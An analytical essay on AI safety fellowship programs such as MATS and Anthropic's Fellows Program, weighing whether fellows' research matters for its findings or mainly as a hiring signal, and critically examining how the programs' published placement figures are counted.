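# What the career outcomes of AI safety fellows show about the value of their research

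## What is the audition model, and what are the alternatives to it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One common way into the field is a fellowship, a fixed-term program in which a newcomer receives a stipend to do a research project under an experienced mentor. Some organizers call their fellowships scholar programs, residencies or camps. Organizers later count how many alumni work in the field and advertise this count, called a placement record, to the next round of applicants.

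A placement record shows where fellows went, but not what role their research played in getting them there. Other researchers might have learned something from a fellow's paper and used it in their own work, or the paper might mainly have shown an employer that the fellow was worth hiring.

### What a fellow does

The organizer of an independent program is not the main employer of its alumni. MATS, a research charity with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one such program and reported 631 alumni in its call for the winter 2027 cohort. Any adult may apply, even without experience in AI safety, but according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, only about 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort received offers. Applicants take a short reasoning test, and those who want to do experimental work may also face a coding assessment of three to five hours. According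 to MATS, mentors then rank the people they would like to work with. Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director, gave the median age of fellows as 27 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. About a fifth had no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already held a doctorate.

The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full-time. A mentor meets the fellow for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff helps when the project stalls. Mentors vary widely in how much they decide. In the autumn 2026 cohort, the mentors of a cybersecurity benchmarks group set the direction and left the tactics to the fellow, while a biosecurity mentor let fellows choose their own topic and told them not to expect help with debugging code. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway and present their work at a closing symposium. Papers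 often come later, because around 75% of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS (2026) estimated that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

In a host-run program, the organizer may itself hire the fellows. One example is the Fellows Program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Anthropic opened the program in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The fellows were not employees, and Anthropic wanted each of them to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. The program now lasts four months and has had more than 200 fellows. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic paid the May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, roughly two and a half times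 the $6,400 a month that MATS offers for winter 2027, though MATS also covers housing and meals. Anthropic said in its listing for those cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, and in a later call for applications that over 65% had published work. The lower figure need not mean a decline, because the two figures cover different groups and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it.

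The two kinds of program overlap. MATS has an "Anthropic Stream" in which Anthropic's researchers pitch projects much as they do in Anthropic's own program, and MATS tells applicants that people from this stream often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Both programs also claim credit for the same study of AI agents, which found $4.6 million worth of exploits in blockchain contracts, and MATS describes the study as a joint project.

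### Stating the view

The audition model is the view that research done in safety fellowships matters mainly as evidence that gets fellows hired, and less for its findings. People who believe parts of it tend to put it in other words. Kidd came close in the interview when he said that MATS tries to give its fellows credibility, which comes from a senior researcher's reference, getting through selection, and a paper with the fellow's name on it. He added that the MATS name is often not enough for a fellow who leaves without a strong piece of work.

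Kidd was talking about what it takes to get a job, and someone could agree with all of it and still think the findings matter more. So the audition model needs a comparison as well as a claim about hiring. Write D for a paper's direct influence, which is any change in what other people know, build or do that comes from the paper's content, whoever employs its author. Write Δp for the amount by which the paper raises its author's chance of getting a job, and V for the difference the author then makes in that job. The paper's career value is then

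Δp × V

and the audition model amounts to the claim that, for the typical fellowship paper, Δp × V is larger than D. Both factors depend on a counterfactual, that is, on what would have happened otherwise. If a lab would have hired the author anyway, Δp is close to zero however good the paper is. If the runner-up for the job would have done it equally well, V is close to zero, and the paper has changed a career without changing much else.

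In a discussion of its summer 2023 cohort, MATS wrote that it expected more impact from its fellows' later research and careers than from the research they did during the program. The audition model also ranks careers above findings, but one can accept that ranking without accepting the model. MATS's reason was that doing research makes people better researchers. It also reported that some mentors play down output so that fellows change direction often and develop better judgment, which is advice that a mentor who saw the project as an audition would be unlikely to give.

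### Four ways a project can do good

The simplest possibility is that other people use the findings. Among the work of its own fellows, Anthropic cites a method for tracing some of the internal steps by which a language model reaches an answer, which the fellows released as open-source software. Another fellow developed a way to block whole families of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic calls that work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections it applied when deploying its models. The tracing method is the clearer example of direct influence because anyone can run it. Anthropic had hosted the fellow whose jailbreak research it used, so it is hard to tell how much of the influence came from the written work and how much from having the fellow on hand.

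A project can also signal ability that an employer cannot see directly. Signals work because weaker candidates find them harder to produce, so a finished paper is a signal if weak researchers rarely finish one. But when a mentor supplies the idea and checks the work every week, the paper is partly evidence about the mentor's ability. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

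Or the work may have a training effect, meaning that it makes the fellow more skilled rather than just providing better evidence of skill they already had. Thomas Larsen, a 2022 fellow who is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, says MATS taught him more than three times as fast as he would have learned alone, in a testimonial the program chose to publish on its home page. In the notation above, a signal raises Δp without changing the fellow's skill. Training can also raise V, because a more skilled person does more once in the job.

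Finally, the fellow meets people. The employers in the MATS interviews gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They said this was because senior staff are scarce, so a team can supervise only a few juniors and needs to avoid bad hires. Contacts can also lead to new organizations. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organization he leads, almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because the program let its founders get to know each other and watch each other work.

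A mentor's reference is hard to classify. It is evidence of ability, and a fellow who spends three months working under a mentor is auditioning in the everyday sense. But a mentor can also vouch for a fellow whose project failed. If fellows get jobs mainly because of references, then fellowships are auditions, but the papers matter little to hiring. This differs from what people usually mean when they say that a paper got somebody a job.

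Alumni credit MATS with several kinds of help. The unsigned analysis also covers a 2025 survey of 123 respondents, of whom 32 credited the program with increased skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common of these answers. The analysis's conclusion that connections and credentials dominate holds only if the other answers are added together, even though one respondent may have given several of them. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and few job-seekers learn exactly why an employer picked them.

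### One line, four histories

Suppose a fellow named Noor has a physics degree and spends twelve weeks working on a method for detecting when a language model hides its reasoning. A year later, the program's records have one line about her: "now works at a lab". Several different histories could have led to that line.

- Engineers at another company, none of whom has met Noor, build her method into their monitoring. The lab hired her for work she did before the fellowship.
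- Nobody uses the method. A hiring manager reads the paper and concludes that Noor can carry a project through, which was just as true before she started.
- The paper is weak, but Noor learned how to design an experiment, and she passes a work test that she would have failed a year earlier.
- The method never works and there is no paper. Her mentor tells a friend at the lab that she was the best person in the cohort.

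Only the second history fits the audition model as stated. Real careers are harder to classify because several channels can operate at once. Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, who was by then at Anthropic. Her paper on steering the behavior of Meta's Llama 2 model won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology, and she joined Anthropic as a research scientist. She described the program as a great way to gain skill quickly and meet collaborators. All four channels could have contributed, and her entry in the placement record would look the same whichever of them mattered.

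### What each account predicts

Although the final line is the same, the accounts differ on things one could in principle observe.

| If the good comes mainly from | Who gets the jobs | When, relative to the paper | Do people who never met the author use the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence | No particular pattern; the author of a useful paper may not even apply | Makes no difference | Yes |
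| Signal | Fellows with a finished, visible paper, above all those with little else to show | After employers can read at least a draft | Not necessarily |
| Training effect | Fellows whose skill rose most, with or without a paper | Any time after the skill has arrived | Not necessarily |
| Contacts and references | Fellows with well-connected mentors, often at the mentor's own employer | Often before the paper | Not necessarily |

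The timing column needs careful reading because employers may see a symposium talk or a draft months before formal publication, and mentors see results as they come in. A job offer that precedes publication is therefore evidence that the published paper wasn't what persuaded the employer, but it is much weaker evidence that the research didn't persuade someone who saw it in progress. Timing still matters because fellows often finish the main phase with little in print. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field when the program ended. If employers hire many such fellows straight away, something other than a list of publications must have convinced them.

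Use by strangers, the last column, is evidence of a paper's direct influence. It can't refute the audition model by itself, because the same paper may also have led to a job for its author that mattered more than that influence. Refuting the model would require comparing the two effects, which is much harder than detecting either.

### Why it matters for choosing a project

If papers are auditions, a fellow should pick a visible project that can be finished in three or four months, with a result that a hiring manager can grasp in a few minutes. A fellow who cares about findings should ask who would do anything differently after reading the paper. These two approaches sometimes lead to the same project, but the second also favors work that is less likely to impress an employer, such as checking whether somebody else's result holds up or starting on a problem too large for one cohort. MATS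 now runs a separate residency of 6 to 24 months, and said when announcing it that foundational problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work humans can no longer review, often take years. If the main benefit of a project is training, the right one is slightly beyond the fellow's ability, even if it fails. If the main benefit is a reference, the choice of mentor matters more than the choice of topic.

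Much of this choice belongs to mentors, who propose the projects in the Anthropic program and in many MATS streams, and some belongs to the people who design the programs. Some employers that MATS interviewed suggested replacing part of the fellowship model with four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would give up the research. On a strict reading of the audition model, this would be an improvement, because the research is only a way to identify able people. Anyone who objects to losing the research already gives some weight to the findings, or to what fellows learn by producing them.

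## Where do alumni go, according to the published counts?

Most published placement figures for AI safety fellowships fall between 78% and 90%. Anthropic's are about half as high, but Anthropic counts only fellows who got a job or an offer at Anthropic. The other figures also differ in what they count. A "placed" fellow may have a salaried job at a safety organization, be a graduate student, or be doing research without an employer, and the programs don't always say which.

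### The MATS figure of 80%

In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. MATS did not explain how it arrived at these figures or say how many people had graduated before 2025. The 80% presumably includes the founders, but MATS did not confirm this.

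MATS had already given the same two figures, 80% and 10%, when it recruited for MATS 9.0, apparently in autumn 2025. Between the two calls, the number of researchers MATS said it had trained rose from over 450 to over 500, their papers from over 115 to over 200, and the citations to those papers from over 5,200 to over 12,300. It seems likelier that MATS counted once and reused the percentages than that as many alumni entered the field as left it.

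In its call for summer 2026, MATS dropped the condition about graduating before 2025 and wrote that about 80% of alumni work in the field. The earlier total of over 450 presumably included the 98 people in the program that had just ended, 75 of whom were going on to the funded extension. That leaves at most about 350 alumni from before 2025, and 80% of 350 is 280 people. The summer 2026 call gives a total of 446 fellows, and 80% of 446 is about 357. Dropping the condition therefore adds more than 70 people to the claim, some of whom may still have been living on a MATS stipend.

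MATS did publish the method behind an older survey, which produced a figure close to 80%. The survey covered alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In early to mid 2024, 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (making AI systems pursue what people intend, and limiting the damage they can do if they don't), and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS added the two groups to get 78%.

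That is about 35 people with some kind of position and 21 without an obvious employer. If MATS had counted only people with a position, including internships, the result would have been 49%. In the later spring 2024 extension cohort, MATS put the share doing independent research at a similar level, 33%. The descriptions of current work that MATS quoted as representative included one from a first-year graduate student continuing research from the program and one from someone working on a project at AI Safety Camp, which is itself a fellowship.

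In the same survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since leaving MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who shared more details, 64% had accepted an offer. That comes to about 25 of the 72 respondents, if those who shared no details did equally well. Many more counted as being in the field. Some of the others must be independent researchers, and some may be founders, doctoral students and people who took a position without competing for it.

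The 80% probably didn't come from a survey like this one. When a reader asked how many alumni went to labs, MATS said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data was incomplete and the missing information was usually public. The 80% may come from that research, although MATS doesn't say so in its calls. If so, someone at MATS had to decide from a web page whether each person's job was an AI safety job, and how to treat the independent researchers. With the 2024 respondents, the decision about independent researchers alone would have moved the result by 29 percentage points.

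### An outside count across nine programs

Christopher Clay, who doesn't run any of the programs, built a dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships during a summer research project, apparently in 2025. He chose programs he thought could lead straight to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of the profiles and GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) for 118. The rest come from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS, several of which prepare people for policy work rather than technical research.

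Clay extracted the career histories partly with AI tools, then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He put the share at about 80%. When asked how he had defined working in the field, he said he had no formal definition and had been eyeballing it. He called the results a rough guide to the direction of things.

A third of the people in this dataset are MATS fellows, so its 80% figure does not independently confirm the MATS figure. If 80% of the MATS fellows were in the field, then about 80% of everyone else must have been too for the total to be 80%. Clay agreed that it would be surprising if all the fellowships kept people in the field as well as MATS does. The dataset also includes current fellows, who are doing AI safety research more or less by definition. If the 80% includes them, it is higher than the share of alumni who found work in the field after their fellowship.

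Clay's figures on repeat fellowships need less judgment, because a fellowship is either on somebody's profile or it isn't. He found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, which implies that 13 had done both. The share who went on to another program varied a good deal:

- ERA: 17 of 84 (20.2%)
- Talos: 12 of 62 (19.4%)
- Apart: 9 of 52 (17.3%)
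- Pivotal: 10 of 67 (14.9%)
- GovAI: 12 of 118 (10.2%)
- PIBBSS: 3 of 31 (9.7%)
- MATS: 15 of 218 (6.9%)

None of the 21 people from Tarbell or the 12 from IAPS had gone on to another program, but those groups are too small to say much about. Including current participants lowers all of these shares, since they have had no chance to do anything afterwards.

Most of the definitions in use would count alumni in a second fellowship as placed, because they are still in the field, even though they have no permanent job. A second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign, since some people may need two three-month programs to change careers. But a single percentage for "working in AI safety" doesn't distinguish a program whose alumni often move to another program from one whose alumni move to employers.

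Repeat fellowships also allow two programs to truthfully count the same person's job as a success. Clay found 13 people who had moved between MATS and SPAR (a part-time research program), 13 between GovAI and ERA, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. The figures for his nine programs add up to 665, 18 more than the 647 people in the dataset, presumably because some people had attended two of the nine. Adding up different programs' placement records would therefore overstate how many people the fellowships have brought into the field.

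Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. In a 2024 MATS survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working or interning on AI capabilities, which means making the systems more powerful. Two more alumni gave that answer after the cut-off, and including them would raise the share to 4.1%. The two counts differ slightly in what they measure, because a lab employee outside the safety team might work on policy or office security, and the MATS respondents classified their own work.

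### What changed in Anthropic's figures

In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, it said that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The first figure counts offers and the second counts fellows who joined, so the two percentages don't show that the program became a less reliable way into Anthropic.

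The two percentages differ mainly because one counts offers and the other counts hires. If both described the same fellows, 40% receiving offers and 35% joining would mean that seven in eight accepted. The later wording is also narrower because it covers people who joined to work on AI safety, so a fellow who took another job at Anthropic would count toward the offers but perhaps not toward the hires.

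The percentages also describe different groups of fellows. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people and has now had more than 200 fellows, so most of the people in any average come from recent cohorts. Offer rates may also differ widely between cohorts. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), an article on a technology jobs site, reported that 25 to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer. If that range reflects differences between cohorts, an average depends heavily on which cohorts it includes.

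Even if the rate did fall, the number of people it represents could have risen a lot. Forty percent of a full pilot cohort of 15 is six people. If 150 of the 200 fellows had finished by the later call, 35% of them would be more than 50 people.

The drop in Anthropic's figures for papers, from over 80% to over 65%, is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic said the 80% was for "previous cohorts", while Rumage said it was for the first cohort alone. The 65% seems to be a share of everyone who has taken part since early 2025. If that includes people still in the program or just out of it, the figure will underestimate how many fellows eventually publish.

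Neither of Anthropic's hiring figures can be compared with the 80% from MATS. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations but gives no number, so the share of its alumni in the field could be anything from 35% upward. MATS said in its MATS 9.0 call that more than 200 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, five other named organizations "and more", but it gives no breakdown by employer.

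### Smaller programs

LASR Labs, a London program in which teams of three or four write a paper with a supervisor, reports the highest figure. In its call for winter 2027, it said that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It had given the same percentage in an earlier call, apparently in autumn 2025, and had since added employers to its list of examples. It gave no method or number of alumni in either call. Unlike the wording MATS uses, its wording would also count someone who worked in AI safety for a year and then left.

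LASR Labs is unusually open about how it helps applicants move into full-time jobs. In its winter 2027 call, it says the program gives them a published result and evidence that they can do research. This is close to the audition model of hiring, but it doesn't settle how much the findings matter.

ARENA is a five-week course in machine-learning skills for safety work rather than a research fellowship, but it reports outcomes in more detail than most fellowships do. On the last day of its May–June 2026 course, ARENA surveyed all 26 people who had completed it. Six had a full-time job in AI safety lined up, six more were in at least one hiring process, eight were applying, and five planned to apply later. The last participant was heading into a neighboring field, the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

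An organizer could accurately report from the same 26 answers that 23% of participants had found jobs or that 96% were pursuing careers in AI safety. But ARENA also asked when the job offers had come, and all six participants with jobs had received their offers before the course began. An organizer who only counted jobs on the last day would have credited the course with six placements it had nothing to do with. ARENA says it played a direct part in only two of the hiring processes still under way. Eight of the 26 were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived.

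ERA, a fellowship that has supported more than 200 people, doesn't publish a rate. Its *Alumni outcomes* page lists 27 alumni with their employers, which include RAND, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. ERA presents the list as a selection of people who are working on risks from advanced AI, so it leaves out more than 85% of alumni. Lists like this also go out of date. ERA places one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while a profile higher up on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

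The safety fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April has no alumni yet, because its pilot began on September 14, 2026 and runs until February 5, 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to finish with a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

| Program and date | How the count was made | Share of whom | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 call | Not stated | Alumni who graduated before 2025, number not given | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% |
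| MATS, 2024 | Survey | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni up to summer 2023 | Alignment or control work, internships, independent research | 78% |
| Nine programs (Clay), apparently 2025 | Profiles, AI tools and personal judgment | 647 alumni and current fellows | No formal definition | About 80% |
| Anthropic, listing for May and July 2026 | Not stated | Previous cohorts | Full-time offer | Over 40% |
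| Anthropic, call for January 2027 | Not stated | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety | Over 35% |
| LASR Labs, call for winter 2027 | Not stated | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given | Went on to work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| ARENA, June 2026 | Survey on the last day | All 26 who completed the course | Full-time AI safety job confirmed | 6 people (23%) |
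| ERA, undated | Selected names | More than 200 fellows | Working on risks from advanced AI | 27 names, no rate |

### Where the counts agree

MATS, LASR Labs and Clay each found that a large majority of the people they counted were in AI safety. Clay and MATS also looked for people doing other work at AI companies or working on capabilities, and found few. These counts would have to be very wrong for most alumni to be leaving the field soon after their fellowship.

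The counts differ much more on jobs. Of those near 80%, only the 2024 MATS survey separates people with a position from people working alone, and about half of its respondents had a position. It is also the oldest of the counts, and all its respondents had finished MATS by summer 2023, so the share with a position may well be higher now.

None of the counts records why anyone was hired. MATS came closest in 2024, when it asked alumni who had got past a first interview how the program had helped. Of these, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could easily recognize, and 8% said it had not contributed. These are the applicants' own opinions, so they don't show what employers thought.

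MATS also found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. It did not report whether the people who had published were the ones who found jobs.

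## Who is missing from the counts, and how far could that move them?

Most of the published counts leave people out. About 85 alumni, for example, did not answer the 2024 MATS survey behind the 78% figure. Programs that look alumni up online also miss people, and they have to decide how to classify each person's job. Most of these errors probably make the published percentages too high, though a few make them too low.

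### People who don't answer

Response bias most likely raises the figures. Alumni with a job in the field have good news to report and are probably still in touch with the program, so they have more reason to respond than someone who has gone back to an ordinary software job. People who want help also have a reason to respond, which lowers the figures somewhat, and 39% of the 2024 respondents told MATS that job recommendations would help them.

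MATS reported that 61% of "scholars" from MATS 5.1, a four-month extension that ran from April to July 2024, were working full-time on AI safety about five months later. But only 18 of the 36 scholars answered the follow-up, so the 61% is 11 people. If none of the 18 who didn't answer were working full-time on safety, the true share was 31%, and if all of them were, it was 81%. Further down in its report, MATS acknowledged that the 17% without a job were three people, and called such cases a partial failure of its own offboarding.

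An earlier survey, at the end of the same extension, had 16 respondents. Most of them had worked from the London office, although almost half of the scholars had worked remotely. MATS had research managers in London, so the respondents were mostly the scholars its staff saw most often.

Late answers may also hint at what the missing alumni are doing, since people who are slow to answer may resemble people who never do. Of the three alumni who said in the 2024 survey that they worked on AI capabilities, two answered after the cutoff. MATS fairly objected that adding only those two would mislead, since several other alumni had also answered late, but it could easily compare all the late answers with the early ones.

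### The 2025 survey

The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions also gives outcomes by cohort, from a MATS survey with 123 respondents run in the third quarter of 2025. The table below converts the percentages to numbers of people. A cohort number ending in .1 means the extension that followed a program, and each person is counted once, under the latest phase they attended.

| Latest phase | Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a top conference | Funding after MATS | At an AI safety organization | At a frontier lab |
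|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 (90%) | 8 (80%) |
| 5.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 (83%) | 3 (50%) |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 6.0 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 11 (100%) | 10 (91%) |
| 6.1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 (100%) | 8 (67%) |
| 7.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
| 7.1 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| 8.0 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 (100%) | 13 (87%) |
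| 8.1 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 17 (94%) | 18 (100%) |

The rows add up to 106 people. The analyst had application data only from the fourth program onward, so the other 17 respondents presumably attended earlier programs. They would have had the most time to settle into the field or leave it.

In the table, 101 of the 106 respondents (95%) are at AI safety organizations, but the analyst's written summary of the same survey gives a share of 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort. The two may define these organizations differently, since the summary refers to safety nonprofits and for-profits, while the table may include safety teams at labs or in government.

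The last column is harder to believe. It lists 86 of the 106 respondents (81%) at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be in both employment columns. That could happen if a safety job at Anthropic counts as both. But at about the same time, MATS claimed only a little over 200 alumni at the labs and several other organizations combined. If 81% of all its fellows had been at frontier labs, the labs alone would have had about 360. The table also lists all four respondents from MATS 5.1 at a frontier lab. In its follow-up to that extension, MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did, and one person who had taken a non-safety technical job at a lab. Others may have joined labs in the months between the two surveys, but the earlier result makes four out of four surprising.

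The results for the newest fellows are the strangest. MATS ran its seventh program in the winter of 2024–25 and so its eighth in the summer of 2025, when the survey went out. Many of the 33 respondents in the last two rows must have still been in the program or just finished it. Yet the table lists 31 of them (94%) at frontier labs, compared with 55 of the 73 earlier fellows (75%). Their publication rate is lower, at 36% compared with 77% for the rest, as one would expect given that they have had less time. Perhaps respondents ticked the kinds of employer they hoped to join, or the analyst read the wrong field. Either seems more likely than labs having hired nearly all of them by the end of the summer.

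The analyst also counted blank answers as "no", which may make the publication and funding columns too low but can't explain employment columns that are too high.

The overview to the MATS analysis (2026), marked as generated on May 10, lists several problems with the data behind the wider review. An application form had swapped two panels of follow-up questions, and the eighth program's applications contained 24 duplicate identifiers. A software fault would have left some columns empty without warning, but it was caught in time. None of this shows that the alumni table is wrong, but similar mistakes could produce a column like the last one, and the analysis has no named author to ask. The publication column is plausible, but no conclusion about where alumni work should rest on this analysis alone.

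### What the missing answers could do

Suppose the 2025 survey had been flawless and 90% of respondents really were in the field. How much would this tell us about everyone else? Let r be the share of alumni who answered, a the rate among those who answered, and b the rate among those who didn't. The overall rate is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b

The survey had 123 respondents out of the 446 fellows that MATS counted for its summer 2026 call, so r is about 28%. Ninety percent of the respondents is 111 people. The survey contains no information about b, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

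| If this share of the other 323 are in the field | The overall rate is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 45%, half the respondents' rate | 57% |
| 76% | 80% |
| 90%, the same as respondents | 90% |
| 100% | 97% |

The worst and best cases are 72 percentage points apart because 72% of people didn't answer. A higher response rate would narrow that range, while better results among respondents would only shift it upward. In the 2024 survey, 46% answered, so if everyone had answered, the 78% could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, and the 49% with a position, including internships, could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

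Nobody thinks that all 323 left the field or that all of them stayed, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about them. The unnamed analyst recommends treating the survey as an upper bound, which assumes that people who didn't answer did no better than those who did. This is reasonable given who tends to answer, and it lowers the top of the range from 97% to 90% while leaving the bottom at 25%.

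Raising the lower bound requires evidence about the people who didn't answer. If at least half of them were in the field, the overall rate would be at least 61%. It would reach the headline figure of 80% only if 76% of them were in the field. That is quite possible, but the survey contains no evidence that 76% is more likely than 50%.

### Looking people up instead

Public profiles can provide career information about alumni who don't answer surveys. Clay's dataset of alumni from nine programs, described in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, has 218 people from MATS, or about half of the 446. If 80% of those 218 were in the field, the worst-case range for all MATS fellows would be 39% to 90%, which is still wide but about 20 points narrower than the range from the 2025 survey.

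But Clay could only include people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who now works in another field may leave it off, so the people he missed were probably less likely to be in the field than those he counted. A program can avoid this problem by searching for each name on its own list of entrants, as MATS was apparently doing in 2024.

Profiles also go out of date. Almost every alumnus has at least one AI safety entry, the fellowship itself, so someone who leaves the field without updating their profile still appears to be in it. This makes the share in the field look too high. Independent researchers who have found a job but not updated their profiles make the share with a position look too low. They don't affect the share in the field, because they count as being in it either way.

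The counts also depend on which jobs are classed as AI safety jobs, which is hard to decide even for the people who do them. Three alumni in the 2024 survey said they worked on capabilities. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which is clearly capabilities work. Another said they were working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would call safety work. One of the descriptions MATS quoted as representative came from a postdoc who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Someone classifying alumni's jobs might well count the postdoc as working in AI safety if they found the postdoc's blog.

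These mistakes can raise or lower the count, though a program that codes its own alumni has an obvious reason to be generous. Suppose a coder classifies 80% of alumni as working in the field. If the coder correctly includes everyone in the field but also includes a quarter of those who aren't, the true share is about 73%. If the coder misses a tenth of the people in the field but wrongly includes nobody, the true share is about 89%.

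Looking up alumni who didn't answer the survey removes some of the uncertainty about missing people but adds uncertainty about the judgment of the person coding their profiles. This is usually worthwhile, because a program can measure how reliable the coding is. It could have someone code the profiles of alumni who did answer the survey, without seeing their answers, and then check how often the coding matched the answers. Where they differed, the program could ask the alumnus.

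### When the count happens, and whose success it is

Fellows may still be living on a program stipend when their outcomes are counted. Most MATS fellows go on to the funded extension, so many of those counted in the first year will be doing AI safety research without a job. In the MATS 5.1 follow-up, MATS defined employment as any paid position, including one in another program that provides an income, so a fellow who moves from one fellowship to the next counts as employed throughout. Counting stipends this way raises the placement rate, most of all for recent cohorts.

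Recent fellows have had less time to publish or find a permanent job, which lowers the share who have done either, but they have also had less time to give up on the field, which can raise the share still in it.

Changes to a program can also distort comparisons between cohorts. In the 2025 survey, 18 of the 20 respondents from MATS 4.0 to 5.1 had received funding after MATS, compared with 16 of the 63 from 7.0 onward. Part of the reason may be that the earlier fellows had had more time to get funding. But in 2024, fellows generally needed a grant from an outside funder to join the extension, whereas MATS now describes it as fully funded. Some of the drop may therefore come from this change in how the extension is funded.

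Programs also choose which cohorts to advertise. One call for summer 2026, sent to a mailing list for language-technology researchers, still applied the 80% figure only to MATS alumni who graduated before 2025. The call that left out this limit therefore seems more likely to have been carelessly shortened than to reflect a new count.

The restriction is sensible because it excludes most people who are still on a stipend. But a program that picks its cutoff after seeing the results can choose one that makes them look better, and readers can't tell whether it did. There is no sign that MATS did this. A fixed rule, such as counting everyone who finished at least a year ago, would remove the doubt.

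Two programs can also count the same person, which inflates any total across programs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 45 of the 218 MATS fellows and 20 of the 62 Talos fellows had done another fellowship. The true overlap is probably larger because, in Clay's view, people are much less likely to list the less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn.

### What a trustworthy record would contain

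A good record would start with everyone who began the program, including people who dropped out, and say what each was doing at fixed dates, perhaps 6, 12 and 24 months after the main phase. Everyone would go into one of a set of written categories, and people nobody could find would have a category of their own. With invented numbers for a program of 100 people, it might look like this:

| Twelve months after the main phase | Fellows |
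|---|---|
| Safety job at a nonprofit, government body or smaller company | 44 |
| Safety job at a frontier lab | 12 |
| Another job at a frontier lab | 3 |
| Independent research with a grant | 9 |
| Doctorate on a safety topic | 8 |
| Extension or another fellowship | 10 |
| Job or study outside the field | 7 |
| Looking for work | 2 |
| Not found | 5 |

Readers could then see which definition was used and choose their own. The share with a safety job is 56%, or at most 61% if all five missing people have one. Including independent researchers, doctoral students and people on stipends raises the share to 83%, or at most 88%. Because so few people are missing, the choice of definition affects the share far more than the missing data could.

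The categories need written rules for awkward cases, such as a security engineer at a lab or a doctoral student who spends half their time on safety. Somebody outside the program should apply the rules, ideally with a second coder working separately, and the program should publish how often the two agreed. Clay shares his raw data only on request because it contains personal information, but a program could give the coders a private list and publish only the totals, without names. It might have to merge categories that contain only one or two people to avoid identifying them.

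Even without other changes, it would help to state exactly what each percentage is a share of. In the summary of its MATS 5.1 report, MATS wrote that 75% of scholars had published in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". Taken literally, this means that about 43% of all scholars had work accepted to a conference, but later in the report MATS wrote that around 57% of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. The report also gives two different times for the follow-up, about five months after the program in one place and three months in another.

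Looking up all 446 MATS fellows would take one coder only about 112 hours, or just under three working weeks, at 15 minutes each. The program could also record what each fellow was doing and which job offers they already had on the day they arrived, so that it doesn't take credit for earlier offers like the six at ARENA.

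## Would the alumni have been hired anyway?

If a program chose 120 promising people well and sent them straight home, 80% of them might still be working in AI safety a year later. Its placement record could be complete and accurate, and still look exactly like that of a program whose alumni all owed it their jobs. Telling the two programs apart requires knowing what each one's alumni would have done without it, which a count of alumni can't show.

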